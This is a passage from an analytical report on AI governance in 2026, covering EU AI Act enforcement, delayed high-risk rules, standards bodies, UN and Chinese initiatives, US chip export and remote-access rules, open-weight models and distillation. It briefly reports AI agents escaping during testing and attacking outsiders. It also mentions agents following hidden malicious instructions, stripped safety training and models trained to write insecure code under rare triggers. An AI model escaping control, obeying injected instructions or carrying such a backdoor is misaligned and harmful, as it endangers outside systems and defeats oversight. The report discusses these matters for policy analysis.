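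The slow pace is partly deliberate. Under procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, a company facing a fine can see the file and respond to preliminary findings, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out. These protections are reasonable, but a developer may release a stronger model before a case ends.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents of summer 2026. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. If the exemption prevails, the law would have a serious gap, because the EU could act against a model that harms its customers but not against one that escapes during testing and attacks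 outsiders, as happened in 2026.

Staffing also limits the AI Office, which had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report about their compute and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office has to rely largely on developers' own accounts.

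Enforcement is also politically risky because the leading developers are American. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Soares reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early anyway, arguing that the first few months would set the tone for years.

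### The postponed rules

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, banks assess borrowers or medical devices work safely. Companies must manage these systems' risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties but did not change those for general-purpose models.

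| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Hidden marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

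The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. For example, a component that only adds convenience to a product no longer counts as a safety component, and most AI in machinery now comes under machinery law. But it added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The best argument for delay was that companies could not yet know how to comply. The standards that would translate the law into technical requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce it. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. This figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Large companies could pay lawyers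 to guess what regulators would want, but small ones would have struggled to do so. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

Critics replied that people who are wrongly refused a job or a loan by a faulty system would have to wait longer for protection. Delay also penalises companies that prepared on time and rewards those that lobbied. A less obvious cost comes from the Act's treatment of older systems. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Postponing the rules for hiring and credit systems by 16 months therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch products that may never have to comply. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.)

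The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the standards. The final law fixes the dates instead, which makes planning easier, but the same problem will return if the standards are late again.

### How a technical standard is made

A technical standard usually begins with a proposal from a national standards body, such as Britain's BSI or Germany's DIN. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), experts from companies, universities and governments write a draft, which the national bodies then comment on and revise. Each country that takes part in the committee has one vote. The final draft passes if at least two-thirds of those countries vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years.

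In the EU, a standard can have legal force without becoming compulsory. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write one that matches the requirements of a law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets those requirements. A company may use another method but has to prove that it is equally good.

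Standards, like mutual recognition of test results, could ease the conflict between speed and security by sparing companies repeated work. If 20 countries each require their own four-week audit of a medical AI system, a team that handles them one after another needs 80 weeks. If all 20 accept a single audit and each adds a week of local checks, the team needs 24 weeks. Standards also allow rival states to cooperate without a treaty, because engineers can agree on how to measure something even when their governments disagree about what to do with the result.

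### Where standards fall short

In December 2023, ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI. A company that follows it must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. Outside auditors can certify that it does so, and customers in many countries recognise the certificate. But the standard covers how an organisation is run and sets no limit on what a model may do, so a certified developer could still release a model that helps criminals break into power grids.

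An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a company complies with the AI Act either. The standard deals largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The European standards bodies therefore decided to write their own quality management standard, so a company may need to meet both standards.

The work of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC shows how long agreement can take. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the responsible committee's first standard was approved only in the summer of 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by letting small groups finish delayed drafts and by skipping the final vote on drafts that already had enough support.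 This saved time but gave the other experts less say.

If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued, the time horizon of frontier models would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. A standard that named particular dangerous abilities could be out of date before publication. Standards for methods, such as how to sample a model's answers or report uncertainty, should last longer. The EU's code of practice took less than a third of the time and did not need a vote by national bodies, but it gives companies less legal certainty than a standard would.

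Companies also have a lot of influence over this work because they can afford to send experts to years of meetings. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the European AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. Companies' experts often know the technology best, but they have reasons to prefer rules that their employers already meet.

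Developers can adopt a standard quickly when it helps them sell their products. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google announced their support within about five months. However, the first version did not specify how a remote server should check who was connecting to it, and the developers added that later. Companies have less reason to agree on a shared safety test, because although they all gain from a common way to connect tools, a test may only show that a company's model is worse than a rival's.

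In the United States, the government's testing institute, CAISI, began work on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It wants agents from different companies to work together securely. To do this, agents need ways to prove their identity, show whom they are acting for and stay within their permissions. Such standards could help investigators trace an agent that attacks someone else's computers. CAISI also wants American companies to lead in international standards bodies.

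Leadership in standards matters because members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A state whose companies' methods become the standard therefore gains an advantage in many markets. China is also seeking this role, and in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool test methods from around the world. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for agents. Companies would then have to build two versions of some products, and the two countries would find it harder to compare test results or incidents.

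### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence, while the Dialogue gives governments, companies and others a place to discuss it. Both cover only non-military AI, which excludes some of the uses governments most fear from their rivals.

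The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposes a list that balances regions, disciplines and gender, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may have the same nationality or work for the same institution. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

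Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chair the panel. Its first report, presented in July 2026, warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, and found that reliable ways to control AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The report estimated that the length of software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, but a faster estimate from METR superseded this figure that November. An annual report will often be out of date on such figures, though it can still give smaller governments a common starting point.

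The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first; most other groups put safety first. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance and proposed a pledge on child safety.

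The meeting produced no binding commitments. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI policy, but others found it too abstract. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

### The American objection

The United States took part in Geneva at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. Its objection to the UN's role goes beyond particular rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to control AI centrally. In New Delhi the following February, he repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

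A body of 193 states is likely to move slowly, and its members include governments that would use AI rules to justify censorship. Strict rules would also disadvantage the United States more than any other country, because it leads in AI. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can regulate a company, so "central control" describes a possible future body much better than it describes these two. Boycotting the panel and the Dialogue would also leave more influence to China.

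The US government does cooperate with partners it chooses. Its Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals among friendly countries. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU. At the summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

The EU hopes to persuade the United States to support global AI rules. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw an opportunity to discuss such rules with the new majority, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. These efforts still need the US president's support, since Congress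 cannot negotiate with other countries on his behalf.

### China's proposals

China presents itself as the defender of a UN-centred system. In July 2025, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Chinese plan calls for more computing infrastructure in developing countries, open-source sharing, cooperation on safety and common standards set through international bodies. Its commitments are general and have no enforcement mechanism.

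Chinese scholars describe the same conflict that Western scholars do. Li (2026), in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, lists "security control versus innovation vitality" among the paradoxes that hold back global rules. Li, who works at a Chinese state think tank, recommends starting with small, practical forms of cooperation and building larger institutions from them.

The case for the new organisation is that it could widen access to AI. Developing countries often cannot afford the best American services, and the American approach offers most to countries that align with Washington. China's open-weight models are already useful to developing countries because governments can adapt them to local languages and keep them if relations with Beijing deteriorate.

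Critics see the organisation as a way to extend Chinese influence. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, and its 29 founding signatories include no Western states and few African ones. If members adopt Chinese standards and train their officials on Chinese systems, switching later will be expensive. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought Chinese help had come more through open models than through diplomacy.

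China's offer can both widen access and extend influence, as can the American packages that the White House wants to sell to allies. A country's dependence will vary with what it accepts. A downloaded model gives China less leverage than a data centre that needs Chinese chips, engineers and updates.

### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the next summit in the Bletchley Park series, the first in a developing country. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit a year earlier.

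They agreed on a voluntary charter to spread access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a shared library of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. Leading developers separately promised to publish findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The declaration does not limit frontier models or require them to be tested.

This probably explains why so many governments could sign. Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit, and the United States endorsed the declaration because it involved none. The result suggests that the United States and China can both support wider access in principle, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept common restrictions.

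### Safety as a condition for development

Many developing countries worry that strict rules written elsewhere will slow them down. Wiaterek and colleagues consider safety and security necessary for lasting innovation. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. They blame a failure to account for local risks, and contrast the project with the International Atomic Energy Agency's technology transfers, which have safety built in.

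The Bataan nuclear plant supports only part of the argument. Its location near a volcano and geological faults contributed to the decision not to open it, but so did corruption, a change of government and the Chernobyl disaster. Bataan shows that a country can waste a great deal of money on technology the public doesn't trust, but not how much a poor country should spend on AI safety when it also needs electricity and teachers. The strongest case is for investments with immediate benefits, such as protecting government networks, testing models in local languages and training people to respond to cyberattacks.

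Wiaterek and colleagues also want developing countries to help write the rules, since generic frameworks often overlook local dangers. In the joint tests by national institutes, models' safeguards were often weaker in languages other than English, which supports this argument. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network, and India is not a member.

### Exclusion as a security problem

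Governments that restrict access to chips and models usually do so for security, but exclusion creates a security problem for the countries affected. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The others rent computing power abroad, and a foreign government or company can cut them off. The UN panel attributes the AI divide to a lack of influence over how AI develops as well as a lack of access.

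The danger is greatest when a model can find software flaws. A bank in Nairobi and a bank in New York may run the same vulnerable program. If only the New York bank can use the best model to find and fix the flaw, criminals who later get a similar model can still attack the Nairobi bank. Even the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, and poorer governments have much less bargaining power. Some rich countries now worry about access too. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

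Unlimited access would create dangers too, because a model that helps defenders can also help attackers, and chips sent to a country with weak controls may end up with smugglers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a possible compromise. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version could give a developing country reliable computing, early security warnings and supervised use of the strongest models for defence. In exchange, the country would protect its chips and let suppliers check where they were. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule contained parts of this bargain, but the United States alone set the terms and could withdraw them.

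## Chip sales, rented computing and open models, May 2025 to November 2026

The Trump administration dropped this bargain on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. But nobody outside the government knew what would replace it. Over the next 18 months, the administration changed its policy several times on which chips Chinese companies could buy. Until November 2026, it left them largely free to rent chips abroad.

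### The H20, banned and allowed again

In April 2025 officials had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The H20 was below the limits on total processing performance (TPP), so the government based the new requirement on the speed of the chip's memory and its connections to other chips. This addressed the criticism that TPP ignores memory, but it left Nvidia with chips it couldn't sell and a $4.5 billion charge.

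In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences to sell the H20 chip in China after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips in China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden means of remote control, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip.

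### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 limit above which officials had normally refused a licence since 2022.

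The bureau put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. The rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau apparently set the limit just above it. Officials no longer presume that they should refuse to license these chips for China. They decide case by case, provided that the exporter certifies the following:

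- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and supplying China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, including remote ones, to keep out military and other barred users.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of the chips in the United States before each shipment.

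The cap still permits large sales. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, more than three times that of a million H20s. On the earlier assumptions, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under a week.

The government arranged to collect its 25 per cent through an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The 25 per cent tariff applies to imported chips in the same performance range but exempts those for American data centres and most other domestic uses, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, and exporters have to bring them to the United States for the laboratory test, so chips on their way to China incur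 the tariff.

Chinese companies ordered few H200s. In February Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the chip in China and didn't know whether the Chinese government would allow imports of it. The government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and companies could also legally rent better American chips abroad, such as Nvidia's B200, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, more than twice the H200's.

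### Chinese-owned companies abroad

Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule merged most of this requirement into its own worldwide licence requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security then declined to enforce. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, exporters weren't sure whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, a year after the confusion began, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older requirement had not lapsed.

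The bureau also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their existing chips until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the bureau did not define the term. The operator of a Chinese-owned data centre in Singapore that had bought chips during the year of confusion could not be certain that it qualified.

Under the January rule, officials consider a Chinese company's request for H200s in Shanghai on its merits, but they still presume they should refuse a request for the same chips from its Singapore subsidiary. One possible reason is that the January conditions apply only to direct shipments from the United States to China, for which the exporter has to identify the users and the government collects its tariff.

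### Should American companies sell?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and officials such as David Sacks argued that chip exports would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips must rework it to switch to Huawei's. If Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei gets those customers and the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Sales to China would also help pay for Nvidia's research, which keeps the United States ahead.

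The argument about dependence rests on what limits Huawei's chip sales. If Huawei has spare factory capacity and too few customers, an H200 sold in China may replace a Huawei chip. If it already sells every chip it can make, the H200 adds to China's computing power. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, which suggests the second case is closer to the truth for now. Exports might still discourage investment in future Chinese factories, though Beijing's subsidies make that less likely.

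The argument about research has a similar problem. When customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, Nvidia gains little revenue by sending some to China, because it could have sold them anyway. The January rule allows exports only if American buyers don't have to wait, so these sales would add revenue mostly when demand is weak or when Chinese buyers want an older chip that others don't.

Opponents reply that computing power is the United States' main advantage. China has skilled researchers and plenty of electricity, but not enough advanced chips. If the United States has 70 units of computing and China ten, as in the estimate published in Foreign Affairs, five more units for China would cut the American lead from seven to one to less than five to one. In January 2026 Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is exaggerated, since buyers use most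 of these chips for ordinary business. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers who would use them. But Amodei's point about scarcity is sound, and Chinese developers have made it too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Dependence on American chips also gives Washington less leverage than the sellers suggest. Washington can stop future deliveries, but chips already in China will work for years. The small number of orders counts against both sides' predictions. Opponents expected China to get large amounts of American computing power, and it did not. The sellers' plan required the Chinese government to be willing to let its companies become dependent.

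### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

The bureau had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to own them. In August 2026 the bureau was studying how Chinese AI companies rented chips this way, after the Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

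Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also moved chips into China without a licence, which was illegal. Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It also says that Huang left in August 2025 (Associated Press, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*).

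No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Singapore investigated whether someone had made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Singapore's authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. Malaysia is also investigating, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry.

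The American response was slow. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police that June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the United States delayed a security measure to keep talking to a rival, which is one of the conflicts that supporters of the strong claim describe.

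Jensen Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, but was back in his post by early December. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100, the ratio used earlier for data centres, that would be about 1.5 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. CNAS's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 was 140,000 chips. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so they don't show a tenfold increase, but both suggest the illegal trade was large enough to matter for frontier training.

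### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

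The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates rented computing by controlling the chips it depends on, without treating all renting as an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Under US export law, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, so it can't avoid the rule by failing to ask.

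The significant volume is anything above 12,000,000 TPP, added up across all the chips involved. With H200s, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For B200s, the figure is about 333 chips. A customer with 760 H200s would need about five weeks for a training run of 10^24 operations, a year for 10^25 and more than ten years for 10^26. Companies can therefore still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a frontier model at one site.

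DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built its January 2025 release, on 2,048 H800s in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. H800s have the same TPP as H200s, and the cluster's total TPP was about 32 million. That is above the threshold, so a company renting a similar cluster abroad would now need a licence. With 760 chips, the same run would take about five months. The threshold would therefore not stop a developer like DeepSeek from completing the run, but would delay it by about three months, in which time the frontier now advances by nearly 80 per cent.

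The bureau anticipated some ways around the limit. Operators have to add up the computing power of data centres that are networked to share work as a single system. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers after it has received its chips, the owner or operator then needs a licence. A licence is also needed when a foreign manufacturer builds the American chips into its own servers, however small a part of the product they are.

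A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, but it could easily divide up the work of answering users' questions or generating sample answers for training. The limit therefore restricts the older kind of training more than these tasks, which take up a growing share of developers' computing.

Data centres that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". They must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it, so meeting the deadline depends heavily on how quickly officials decide. Morrison Foerster consider some of the bureau's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable, which makes it harder for operators to judge whether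 they have already broken the rules.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exempts a large, ordinary line of business, but the same chips can train a language model overnight. An operator would have to monitor how its customer used the chips or trust the customer's word.

The bureau also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. It can add other countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports, but they need one to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers. A Brazilian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without one.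 This may be reasonable if American companies are easier for Washington to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export law.

Finally, the bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on the weights of closed models. The table shows how American rules now treat a Chinese company that has no military connections and isn't on a US blacklist.

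| What the company wants | How officials treat it |
|---|---|
| H200s for its own use in China | Case by case, under the January conditions |
| More powerful chips, such as B200s, in China | Normally refuse |
| H200s for a subsidiary in another country | Normally refuse |
| To rent more than 12,000,000 TPP at an overseas data centre | Case by case |
| To rent less than that | No licence for the rental itself |

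Some members of Congress want stricter laws. The House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to cover remote access to chips. This would give the policy a firmer basis, since the November rule works only through the shipment or transfer of chips. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. A law would be harder for the next commerce secretary to reverse than a regulation, which would help companies plan but leave a president with less to offer China in negotiations.

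### Have the controls worked?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared developers would need fewer chips. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

R1 shows that a skilled team with about 2,000 chips could get close to the best American models within months of their release. But DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the rules tightened in October 2023, so R1 doesn't show what such a team could do under the tighter rules or without American chips. The figure of 57 days covers only the final training run of V3, not the experiments before it. Developers with more chips can try more ideas, so a shortage may hold a company back even if its final run takes little compute.

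Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) gives a better picture of the shortage by comparing Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Huawei site has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has abundant energy, but Huawei can't make nearly as many chips as Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of electricity.

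This comparison measures how concentrated computing is, which matters for the largest training runs. It is less informative about national totals, where the estimated gap is seven to one, half as wide as the gap between the two sites. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and may own some that nobody has counted. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the controls from the effect of American spending. SpaceX would probably have built a larger data centre than Huawei even if Huawei could have bought from Nvidia, although the gap would surely have been smaller.

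In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run the model on them, which will help other companies do the same. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can serve a modern model to real users, and that dependence on Nvidia's software is weakening. But training is harder to spread across many chips than answering users' questions is, so DeepSeek's statement doesn't show that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model. It also doesn't show that Huawei can make enough of them to replace Nvidia's.

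This evidence suggests that the controls have limited Chinese developers' computing power without keeping their models far behind in capability. It also suggests that the controls have given Chinese companies a strong reason to make Huawei's chips work.

### Models that nobody can recall

Chip controls do little to limit the use of a model whose weights are already public. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Releasing models this way spreads innovation across borders quickly, because developers can build on work that others have already paid for. It also suits Chinese companies that are short of chips, since users run the models on their own.

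American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report that called this trend a security risk and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. They warned that removing Chinese models later would take years.

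The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends customers' data to a server in China, the Chinese government may be able to obtain that data. If it runs the model on its own computers and keeps them properly isolated, the developer can't see the data or switch the model off. The model itself may still have flaws, accidental or deliberate. CAISI, the US testing institute, found in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and nobody can reliably rule that out by inspecting the weights.

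These concerns justify keeping poorly tested models away from power grids and military networks. They are a weaker argument for a ban based on nationality, since an American model with the same weakness would be just as easy to hijack. The chairmen may also overstate how hard models are to remove in many uses. A company can often replace one chatbot with another by changing a few settings and repeating its tests, though a model it has trained extensively on its own data is harder to replace.

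The more general objection to open weights applies to American models too. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a criminal's account, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies other people hold. Users can also remove the safeguards, as researchers did in 2023 when they undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A mistaken decision to publish a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself could not be reversed.

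Supporters of open models want each release judged by the risk it adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should measure this risk against that of closed models and existing tools such as search engines. A model that repeats information found in a library adds little danger, and restricting it would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department similarly found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

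Openness can also improve safety, because outside researchers can test new safeguards on an open model, which they can't do through a company's website. Open models keep prices down through competition, and they give a fallback to governments that fear losing access to American services. These benefits are greatest for countries that can't afford to train their own models.

The risk that an open model adds depends on when it is released. In 2024 the best open models gave criminals little that they couldn't get elsewhere. By 2026 some closed models could attack computer networks on their own, so the first open model with the same ability would add a great deal of risk. Defenders with access to the closed model could repair flaws before the open one arrived. Developers could test each model for such abilities before publishing it and delay only the dangerous ones, which would leave most open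 models unrestricted. This would work only if Chinese and American developers both did it, because a single release makes an ability available everywhere.

### Distillation

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their closed models through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

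Sixteen million exchanges could not have replaced ordinary training, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, but distillation needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of smaller open models with about 800,000 examples generated with R1, a twentieth of Anthropic's figure. However, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so its evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek owes its success to Claude. Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts.

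Distillation is a common and often legitimate technique. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to distil R1. The complaint is about breaking a supplier's terms and using false accounts. American developers have a weak case against copying itself, since they trained their own models on books and websites without asking most of the authors. They have a better argument on security, because a copy may acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier then publishes the weights, those abilities become available to everyone.

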